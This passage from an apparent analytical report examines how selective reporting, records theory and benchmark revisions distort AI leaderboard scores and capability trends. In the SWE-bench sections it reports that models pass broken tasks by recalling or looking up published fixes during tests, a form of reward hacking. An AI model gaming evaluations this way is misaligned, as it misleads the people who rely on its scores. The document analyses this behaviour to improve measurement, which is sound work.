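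Variants can also differ in quality. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A gain from choosing the better variant would survive a retest, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is useful. Singh and colleagues answer that a developer with many attempts can overtake a rival with only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. Both are right, because the final score can be accurate for the released model while the ranking is weak evidence of which developer builds better models. The software developer Simon Willison adds that hiding the other scores deprives the public of information about how well each company is doing.

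A model can also be better at winning votes without being better in general. After the Llama 4 release, the organisers said that Meta should have made clear that its entry was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Collecting more votes on that version would not have corrected the impression it gave of the model other people could download. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in training from 0 to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there were limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

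Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score and to limit private tests, for instance to three variants at a time. The organisers still allow private testing of multiple variants, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, but they label a score preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes after its release. Arena's April 2026 policy also requires written confirmation that a model with a pre-release score is identical to the one its developer will release.

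### Settings and benchmarks

Developers can gain the same advantage by testing one model at several settings. If four reasoning settings are equally good, the best of the four results will on average be about one standard error too high, or 5 points on the 100-question test. An index that keeps each model's best score on each benchmark includes this bias, which is larger for models with more runs. Some settings really are better, and a developer has good reason to recommend the best one. The developer can avoid the bias by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

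A release announcement may also list dozens of benchmarks. If a new model is exactly as good as its rival and the two are compared on 20 independent tests, the new model will almost certainly lead on at least one. It also has a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant lead, because each test has a 2.5% chance of producing one in its favour (1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40). Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so the exact odds differ. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 tests would have to meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%.

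Counting wins can even point to the wrong model. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and gives them these results:

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | 95% interval for Galleon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought wins on HumanEval and MGSM, by wider margins than Galleon's on MATH. But HumanEval is small, and MGSM repeats the same 250 questions in several languages. After Miller accounts for this, only Galleon's lead on MATH is clear.

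### Retests on fresh questions

The most direct way to remove the selection effect is to choose the winning model on one set of questions and measure it on another. The model's score on the second set is free of the effect because that set wasn't used to choose it.

Rankings have often survived such retests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing classifiers on new sets of images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers had competed for years. On one of these sets, the top eleven lost only 0.5 to 0.8 points, and none moved by more than one place. This is good evidence that years of competition on the same images had not made the ranking meaningless. Still, eight of the eleven changed places, including the top two, which had tied for the record at 96.2% on the original images.

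Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found similar stability in a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. Kaggle calculated public scores on 3,600 photos during the contest and final scores on another 8,400. After 1,785 submissions, the public and final scores of the top 50 differed by no more than chance could explain. The winner's lead was less secure, since the top submission differed significantly from only two of the next nine after correction for multiple comparisons.

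Both cases had thousands of test items, far more than many current AI benchmarks. They also predate large language models, whose training data may include test questions. Good results on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence that a narrow lead on a small public benchmark would last.

### The Ladder

Repeated feedback can inflate a score more than a single choice of the best result. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up each list's slight advantage over chance, so the attacker's public score climbs well above 50%, but accuracy on other questions stays at 50%.

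Their defence, the Ladder, limits what a participant learns from each submission:

1. The organiser scores the new submission in private.
2. If it beats the participant's published best by more than a fixed margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again.

With a margin of 2 points, successive scores of 60.3, 61.1, 62.7 and 63.5 would appear as 60, 60, 62 and 62. The participant cannot tell whether the second submission was slightly better or much worse than the first, and so cannot build on small random gains.

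With k submissions and n test items, the attack can inflate a score on an ordinary leaderboard by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly increases with more submissions. A follow-up, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A developer with many anonymous variants would be in a similar position.

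Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. This is a low threshold, since an equally good submission has roughly a 16% chance of passing it by luck. But each success raises the score that the next submission must beat, so lucky gains become rarer. The Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin. It works only if the organiser keeps the answers secret and runs every test, so it cannot stop a developer from repeatedly testing its models on a public benchmark.

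### Plans and probabilities

When developers run their own tests, publishing an evaluation plan in advance can help limit selective reporting. The plan should name the main benchmarks, the model and setting, the number of runs, and the rival model for comparison, and it should commit the developer to reporting every result. Developers can then use Miller's formula to check whether the test is large enough to detect the improvement they expect. They can still explore other settings and benchmarks, but readers will know which results they picked afterwards.

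Testers can also report the probability that the new model is better. Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of plausible true scores for each model from its Bayesian distribution and count how often the new model's score is higher. If the new model solves 42 of the 43 FrontierMath problems and the old one solves 41, the probability that the new model is better is about 69%. If the old one solves 40, the probability is about 82%. These figures use only the totals, and question-by-question results could make them more precise.

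The calculation does not by itself correct for selection. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants on 100 questions and publishes the best, which scores 58%. A rival of the same true ability scores 50% in its only test. From these two scores, the calculation gives an 87% probability that the published variant is better, although the two are equal. To correct for the selection, the analyst has to include the other nine results or use the published variant's score on a retest.

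Small gains between records on the Epoch Capabilities Index leave similar doubt about whether the newer model is better. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 in April 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 162.5 in June, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly normal, there is only about a 61% chance that Fable 5 is more capable. Both models are clearly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record in November 2025 with a score of 153.1 and an interval with an upper limit of 155.1.

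## How often records should be expected

Luck may produce a single narrow record, and it can also produce a series of them, because each new result is another chance to beat the old best. Analysts can use the mathematical theory of records to calculate how many records to expect when nothing is improving, then compare that number with the number AI models have set.

### Records without improvement

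Suppose testers collect n independent results, one after another, from the same distribution, with no ties. The nth result is a record if it is the highest so far, and the first result counts as a record by convention. Each of the n results is equally likely to be the highest, since they differ only in their place in the sequence. The chance that the nth result is a record is therefore 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution.

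Adding these chances gives the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Three results can arrive in six equally likely orders. One order (lowest, middle, highest) contains three records, three orders contain two, and two contain one. The average number of records is therefore 11/6, which equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. The expected number is 2.9 for ten results, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in results adds only about 2.3 records.

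Krug's *Records in a changing world* shows that record events are also independent of each other. Learning that the 50th result was a record does not change the 1% chance that the 100th will be one. The variance of the count is therefore the sum of (1/k)(1 − 1/k) for k from 1 to n. For 100 results the standard deviation is 1.9, so seven records would not be unusual.

Records become rarer as results accumulate. The probability that results n + 1 to m contain no record is n/m, because the highest of all m must then be among the first n. After 100 results, there is an even chance that the next 100 will contain no record, and after 200 results, the same is true of the next 200. Very long waits are common enough to make the average wait for the next record infinite.

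### A growing field

Olympic records fall more often than the 1/n law allows. In 1975 Yang proposed an explanation in which athletes don't get any better but their number grows. If N_k equally good entrants compete in period k, the best result so far comes from the latest period with probability

N_n / (N_1 + N_2 + … + N_n).

This is the same symmetry argument, since every entrant is equally likely to hold the best result. If the field grows by a factor λ each period, the earlier fields are 1/λ, 1/λ² and so on of the size of the latest one. The chance of a record in each period then tends to

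1 / (1 + 1/λ + 1/λ² + …) = 1 − 1/λ.

If the number of entrants doubles every year, about half of all entrants so far arrived in the latest year, so the chance of a new record stays at about 50% a year even if entrants don't improve.

Yang estimated that the pool of Olympic athletes grew by 8% between Games. At that rate, the long-run chance of a record in each event is 7%, or about four records in 51 events. Yang concluded that population growth was too slow to explain how often records were broken. *A Survival Analysis of the Duration of Olympic Records* (2012) forecast between 20 and 31 records in 51 events at the 2012 Games.

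### Steady improvement

Ballerini and Resnick (1985) let quality itself rise. In their model the nth result is

X_n = Y_n + cn,

where the Y_n are independent draws from one distribution and c is the drift, the average improvement from one result to the next. They proved that if c is positive and the distribution has a finite mean, the chance of a record settles at a positive constant. Old results fall so far behind that a new one competes only with fairly recent ones.

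The constant is usually hard to calculate, but it has a simple form for the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below y is F(y) = exp(−e^(−y)), with a standard deviation of 1.28 units. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the calculation. If the random part of the newest result is y, a result from k steps earlier is lower with probability F(y + ck), which for this distribution equals F(y) raised to the power e^(−ck). Multiplying over all earlier results and averaging over y gives

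chance that the nth result is a record = 1 / (1 + e^(−c) + … + e^(−(n−1)c)) = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc)).

As n grows, this tends to 1 − e^(−c), which is 9.5% for a drift of 0.1 units per result, 39% for 0.5 and 63% for 1. As c shrinks to zero, the formula reduces to 1/n.

The growing field leads to the same formula if λ = e^c, because the best of many Gumbel results is itself a Gumbel result, shifted upwards by the logarithm of the number of entrants. Someone who sees only the best result of each year therefore cannot tell whether the field is doubling every year or quality is rising by 0.69 units a year. An analyst needs the number of entrants to distinguish the two.

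The drift c is also measured relative to the scatter of the results, so if both the yearly improvement and the scatter double, records come just as often. Slow improvement barely affects the expected number of records. With a drift of 0.01, quality rises by one unit over 100 results, but the expected number increases only from 5.2 to 5.7. A small number of records is therefore weak evidence that nothing has improved.

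### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores includes 226 models released from GPT-4 onwards. Of these, 18 set a record by scoring higher than every earlier model in the table, counting GPT-4 as the first record and allowing at most one record per release day. The 1/n law predicts an average of 6.0 records, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and a less than 1 in 50,000 chance of 18 or more.

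| Release period | Models scored | Records | Expected without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from GPT-4 | 46 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 62 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 60 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 2026, to mid-August | 58 | 4 | 0.3 |

There were fewer records than expected in 2023 because the count starts with GPT-4, an exceptional model. An ordinary draw would have had a 1 in 46 chance of staying ahead for the rest of the year. From 2024 on, there were 17 records, while the law predicts fewer than two.

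Growth in the number of models cannot explain the difference, because the expected numbers already account for how many models there are. Many of the 226 models were never serious contenders, since every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. But leaving out the weaker models would change little, because the law would still give 4.7 expected records with only 60 models.

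The comparison rules out independent results from one unchanging distribution, but it doesn't prove improvement, because results that build on each other can also produce many records. In a symmetric random walk, each result equals the previous one plus a random step that is equally likely to go up or down. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) gives the average number of records in a long walk as about √(4n/π), or 17 for 226 results. The ECI's 18 records would be unsurprising in such a walk, even though the walk has no tendency to rise.

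A symmetric walk would also produce as many record lows as record highs. The ECI table has only three record lows, again counting GPT-4, and the last was in April 2023. Testers may be less interested in weak new models, which would reduce the number of lows, but such a large imbalance fits a general rise in ability much better than a symmetric walk. The frontier's 36-point rise between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 is more direct evidence.

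### Why AI releases are not independent draws

Companies release families of related models, so a single advance can produce several records. GPT-5 set a record in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro beat it by 0.3 points two months later. In eight of the 17 records after GPT-4, OpenAI overtook one of its own models.

Developers can also withhold models that would not lead. A company that trained 100 models of unchanging average quality, and released only those that beat all its earlier ones, would release about five. Outsiders would see a record with every release, even though the company's methods had not improved. The ECI table includes many models that did not lead when they came out, so developers don't withhold all of them, but nobody outside the companies knows how many candidates each flagship model had to beat.

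Ties become common near a benchmark's ceiling. Wergen distinguishes strong records, which must beat the old best, from weak records, which may equal it. On a test with a fixed set of possible scores, strong records eventually stop, but weak ones can continue indefinitely. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, has 43 problems, so once a model has solved 42, only one more strong record is possible. The ECI has no maximum score, but it depends on benchmarks that do.

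### Frequency, size and spacing

Epoch AI has also measured how long each ECI leader stayed on top. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then to June 2026 there were 17 leaders, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The longest stay was 98 days, by o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but these changes are between models, often two from the same company.

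Seven weeks is a short time to lead, but the length of a lead depends on how companies divide their progress into releases. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year and one company makes all the advances. If it releases a model every six weeks, it sets about nine records a year, each by about 1.6 points. If it releases two models a year, it sets two records, each by 7 points, though the pace of progress is the same. Frequent records show that the frontier has kept rising, but an analyst needs the scores and dates to estimate how fast.

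The size of a record is informative in some cases. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, study records that beat the old best by more than a margin δ. For Gumbel results with drift, the long-run chance of such a record is

1 / (1 + e^δ / (e^c − 1)).

With a drift of 0.1, 9.5% of results are records and 3.7% are records by more than one unit, so about 39% of records beat the previous record by that much. The share is about 37% without drift and rises clearly only with rapid improvement, reaching 61% with a drift of 1. A big jump can therefore occur in a field that is hardly improving. Wergen notes that when the upper tail of the distribution is thinner than exponential, as in a normal distribution, the margins shrink from record to record unless something improves. In that case, margins that stay large over many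 records are evidence of improvement.

The margins between successive records on the ECI have not shrunk. The first four records after GPT-4 beat the previous one by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1 then gained 6.6 and 6.0 points, over a third of the whole rise since GPT-4, and the 11 later records gained an average of 1.8. But four of the 17 margins were under one point, much less than the uncertainty in the scores. One of these four records, set by Claude Fable 5, does not appear in the edition Epoch AI used to measure how long each model held the lead. In that edition, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. Epoch AI says that several models would have held the lead for moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

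The spacing of records most clearly distinguishes an improving field from a static one. The waits between records keep growing in a static field but have a stable average when improvement is steady. From 2024 to mid-August 2026, 17 of 180 models (about 9%) set ECI records, and the rate showed no sign of the steep decline that the 1/n law implies.

The stays at the top were also more regular than chance would produce. If a new leader were equally likely to appear on any day, the standard deviation of the stays would be about equal to their average. In the September table, the 16 completed stays after GPT-4 averaged 52 days, with a standard deviation of less than 25 days. Companies' release schedules could explain this. Drift may also contribute, since Franke and colleagues found in simulations that records tend to repel each other for several distributions. However, *Correlations between record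 events in sequences of random variables* (2011) reports a slight attraction for the exponential distribution.

A recent gap without records is weak evidence of a slowdown unless it is long. After Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the next 20 models in the table failed to beat it. If each model had a 9.4% chance of setting a record, independently of the others, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be 14%. The probability would fall to 5% after about 30 failures in a row.

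## What revisions to tests and scores do to records and trends

Organisations that run benchmarks often revise them after publishing results. They repair faulty tasks, change how they mark answers, replace tests in an index or correct the formula behind a score. A revision can raise or lower every score even when the models have not changed. It can also change the models' ranking, and if it moves recent scores more than old ones, it changes the slope of the trend. Statisticians call each dated edition of a data series a vintage.

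### Tasks that nobody can pass

If a share e of a benchmark's tasks is impossible to pass, for example because the answer on file is wrong, even a perfect model scores only 1 − e. Suppose 30% of the tasks are impossible and each year's best model gains one logit on the sound ones:

| Year | Score on sound tasks | Score on the whole test | Yearly gain in the whole-test logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 19% | – |
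| 2 | 50% | 35% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 88% | 62% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 95% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 6 | 98% | 69% | 0.09 |

The models improve at a constant pace, but the published score seems to stall just below 70%. Switching to the logit doesn't help, because it is suited to scores that can approach 100%. Dividing each score by 0.7 would recover the scores on sound tasks, but analysts rarely know e before a test is audited. The models stay in the same order because every score shrinks by the same factor. The gaps between the scores also shrink, so they are harder to distinguish from chance.

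In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, after human review, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, which together make up 38% of that tier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar, as would be expected if the errors had lowered every model's score.

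Scores for two systems before and after the revision allow a rough check. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting firm, gathered scores from several sources. GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one, and Google's AI co-mathematician went from 48% to 75.6%. If all the faulty problems had been impossible, the old scores should have been 62% of the new ones, or 45% for GPT-5.5 and 47% for the Google system. The prediction for the Google system is about 1 point too low. The prediction for GPT-5.5 is 10 points too high, but a score on the old set of 48 private problems has a standard error of about 7 points, and the test settings may have differed. On this estimate, the repairs account for about 28 of the 37 points GPT-5.5 gained.

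Combining scores from the two versions would make the repairs look like progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, on the old Tier 4. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on that version, a gain of 23 points. Comparing GPT-5 Pro's old score with GPT-5.5's 72.5% on the new version would inflate the gain to 60 points.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were not in the task description. For instance, one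 task's tests rejected any correct fix that did not name a function get_annotation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

About 16% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, so the highest achievable score is about 84%. The best models' scores had risen from 90% to 97% of that maximum in six months, which left little room for improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because of their faults. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task description did not call for but that appears in the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that the model had seen such material in training, and it got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or task wording from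 memory. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could find faults that lower scores but would miss most faults that raise them.

### A score above the ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives two counts of broken tasks among the 731 in the public set. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 (27.4%). Experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%). If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%, but the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

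Let q be the success rate on sound tasks and f the success rate on broken ones. Then

score = (1 − e)q + ef.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Even if the model solved every sound task, 56 of those passes were on broken tasks by the first count, and 105 by the second. So f, the share of broken tasks the model passed, is at least 28% by the first count and at least 42% by the second. If the model solved a more realistic 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed over half of the broken ones.

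Some broken tasks are also too easy, because their tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks). These are too few to explain the score. To reach that score, a model that passed all of them would still need to pass at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. Those other tasks have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, all of which should make them harder.

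Some of the "broken" tasks must therefore be solvable. A model may guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, remember the published fix from its training data, or look the fix up during the test. Jain found good evidence that models look fixes up in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. When he blocked most internet access and removed the projects' later history, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and promotes its own benchmark, but the score of Cursor's own model fell even more, by 20.7 points.

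Impossible tasks flatten the trend near the top, while leaked answers make it steeper if newer models are better at finding them. The 80.3% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of coding ability, and the audit's overall count of broken tasks is not enough to tell which. To find out, someone would have to repair the tasks, block access to the leaked answers and rerun the old and new models.

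### Marking answers again

Scores can change when a benchmark's developer corrects a grading error or a faulty problem. The log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one correction of each kind from January 2026. In the first, only the grading program was at fault, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gained a point. In the second, the problem statement was wrong, which made the stored answers useless. Epoch AI ran the corrected problem only on models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

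The shortcut is reasonable, since a model below 10% would probably have failed anyway. But a partial re-run can raise only the scores of the models it includes. If one of the weaker models left out would have solved the problem, its score is now 2 points too low compared with the leaders', and the trend is slightly too steep.

A change in November 2025 carries a similar risk. Epoch AI raised its limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) tenfold and re-ran a selection of recent, high-performing models. It made the change because models were increasingly exceeding the old limit. This suggests that the limit had little effect on early models' scores, though the exact effect is unknown without re-running them.

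When scores are close together, a small revision can change which model holds the record. ARC Prize's March 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3 gave the best result at launch as 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision, the best result was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The difference of 0.13 points is negligible compared with the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored with the Standard harness in September. It matters more when progress is expressed as a ratio, because Astra's score is 169 times the first figure and 125 times the second.

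### New versions of an index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines several tests in its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3. Replacing just two tests in an index that averages ten can lower a score by this much. A model that scores 95% on each of the two old tests and 55% on each of the two new ones loses 8 points.

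Publishers have good reasons for such changes, since some tests become saturated and others turn out to be flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Besides changing the level of scores, a new mix of tests gives different skills more weight, which can reorder the models. Harder tests also leave the leaders more room to improve, which can make the trend steeper. A later model that scored 58 on version 4.3 would beat Astra by 5 points, but it would look worse than Astra on a chart that still showed Astra at 61.

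Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change even when Epoch AI keeps the same benchmarks and method, because the index estimates all models and benchmarks together. In the made-up example from the first section, model B's scores put the hard test 5 units above the easy one, which put model C 5 units above model A. Suppose a new model also takes both tests and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Its logits are about 2 and −2, which imply that the tests are only 4 units apart. A least-squares fit to the logits then gives a gap of 4.5, so C's lead over A falls from 5 to 4.5 even though C has not been retested.

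Revising the estimate for either of the two models that fix the scale can have a wider effect. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 0 on the underlying scale, GPT-5 is at 5 and a later model is at 7.5. Fixing the first two at 130 and 150 on the index makes each unit worth 4 points, so the later model gets 160. If new test results move GPT-5 to 5.5, each unit is worth only about 3.6 points, and the later model falls to about 157. Every other distance on the index shrinks in the same proportion, and so does the slope of the trend.

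Changes between editions have been small. GPT-4 rose from 125.8 in an earlier edition to 126.2 in the one Epoch AI used in September 2026, and o1 rose from 142.3 to 142.7. Shifts of this size hardly affect a trend over several years, but they can decide a narrow record, as with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, whose order depends on the edition. The intervals also tend to be wider far from the two fixed models. In September the 90% interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5, but 6.4 points for Fable 5 and 9.3 points for GPT-4. The two ends of the trend line are therefore the most open to revision.

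### METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite of tasks, TH1, with TH1.1. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that models could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

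| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. The additional long tasks also made the estimate less uncertain, lowering the upper end of its interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

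Most of the new values lie within the old intervals, so the changes to single models look unremarkable. But both versions of GPT-4 moved down and all the recent models moved up, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which means 26% more doublings a year.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends. It also warns against relying too much on the overlap with the old intervals. Those intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old ones, so one would expect smaller changes.

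METR switched testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran the old tasks on both systems with five models. The new software alone lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizon with either system (o3 had 116 and 119 minutes). METR concludes that most of the change came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software. Still, a single estimate can shift considerably, as those for o3 and Sonnet 4.5 did on the old tasks.

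METR re-ran only 14 of the 33 models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, so for the full trend since 2019 METR combined those models' TH1 values with TH1.1 values for later models. This trend, which METR labelled "stitched", had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as on TH1. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because if the new suite lowered GPT-3.5's horizon as much as it lowered GPT-4's, the true TH1.1 trend would be steeper than the stitched one.

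### How a splice creates a false acceleration

A splice is more dangerous when the reader doesn't know about it. Suppose an analyst has TH1 values for GPT-4 (March 2023) and o3 (April 2025), and adds GPT-5 (August 2025) from the newer table. The series then reads 5.4, 94 and 214 minutes. Dividing the days between releases by the number of doublings gives these doubling times:

| Period | All TH1 | All TH1.1 | Spliced |
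|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o3 (764 days) | 185 days | 149 days | 185 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 (113 days) | 204 days | 137 days | 95 days |

The pace is nearly constant within each suite, slowing slightly on TH1 and speeding up slightly on TH1.1. In the spliced series, the pace almost doubles. Two points are too few to estimate a trend well, but all three columns use the same models and dates, so the difference must come from mixing the suites.

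GPT-5's horizon is 1.55 times as long on TH1.1 as on TH1, a difference of 0.63 of a doubling. The splice adds all of this to a period of 113 days in which TH1 shows only 0.55 of a doubling. The same jump spread over the previous 764 days would have shortened the doubling time only from 185 to 161 days. Splices near the end of a series are therefore the most misleading, and they usually occur there because the newest models are the ones tested on the newest suite.

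The analyst could link the two suites through o3, which METR measured on both. Multiplying GPT-4's old value by 121/94 gives 7.0, so the series becomes 7.0, 121 and 214 minutes. The doubling times are then 185 and 137 days, and the apparent speed-up shrinks from a factor of 1.95 to 1.35. Some speed-up remains because linking through one model removes the jump in level but keeps the old suite's slope for the early period. GPT-4's actual value on TH1.1 was 3.5 minutes, half the linked value.

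### The penalty term

METR also revised its horizons without changing any tasks or test runs. Until March 3, 2026, its calculation contained a mistake, which METR explains in a post on modelling assumptions. For each model's curve, METR was supposed to choose the 50% horizon h and the slope β that maximise the log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve predicts the results. Instead, the software maximised

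C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

Statisticians call such a penalty regularization and often use one to stop a fit from following noise. Here the penalty was larger for steeper curves, so it made every curve slightly too shallow.

The effect on the horizon depends on where the tasks are. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than the horizon of a very strong model, so the data fix its curve mainly on that side. Suppose the data show that a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks, where the odds are 7 to 3. Its 50% horizon is then

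h = 4 hours × (7/3)^(1/β).

The 50% horizon, h, is 13.4 hours with a slope of 0.7 and 11.5 hours with a slope of 0.8, because a steeper curve falls to 50% sooner. Removing the penalty would thus cut the 50% horizon by 14% but raise the 80% horizon from 111 to 122 minutes.

For a very weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the same change of slope moves the 50% horizon the other way. If the model completes 30% of ten-minute tasks, its horizon rises from 3.0 to 3.5 minutes. Models of intermediate strength have many tasks on both sides of their horizons, which keep the midpoint of the curve in place.

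METR's correction fits this account. It cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, while 80% horizons generally rose. A 20% cut equals 0.32 of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The larger cuts to recent models also made the trend in 50% horizons a little less steep. METR left the penalty in its code but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Other modelling choices also matter most for models near the top of the suite.

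The January value of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore predates the correction, even though it is labeled TH1.1. A suite's name is not enough to identify a value's vintage, and a chart that combines values from January with values from after March 3 is also spliced.

### Keeping a series comparable

After a revision, recalculating the whole series is safest. A change in marking or statistics usually requires only the stored results, which is why METR could apply its March correction to all its TH1.1 models. New or repaired tasks require new runs, and these should include old models as well as the current leaders, because the early points affect the slope as much as the recent ones. Developers eventually withdraw old models, however. METR tested o1-preview and one early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with its old software before those models became unavailable.

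When old models can no longer be run, analysts have to link the editions of a test through models measured on both, preferably several. Among the five recent models in METR's table, the ratio of the new horizon to the old ranges from 1.07 to 1.55, with a geometric mean of 1.23. Claude Opus 4.1 had a TH1 horizon of 114 minutes, so the mean ratio gives an estimate of about 140 minutes on TH1.1, and the individual ratios give estimates from 122 to 177 minutes. The ratios for the two versions of GPT-4 are much lower, at 0.65 and 0.42. Analysts should therefore use linking models close in ability to the model whose score they are converting, and mark converted values as estimates on the chart.

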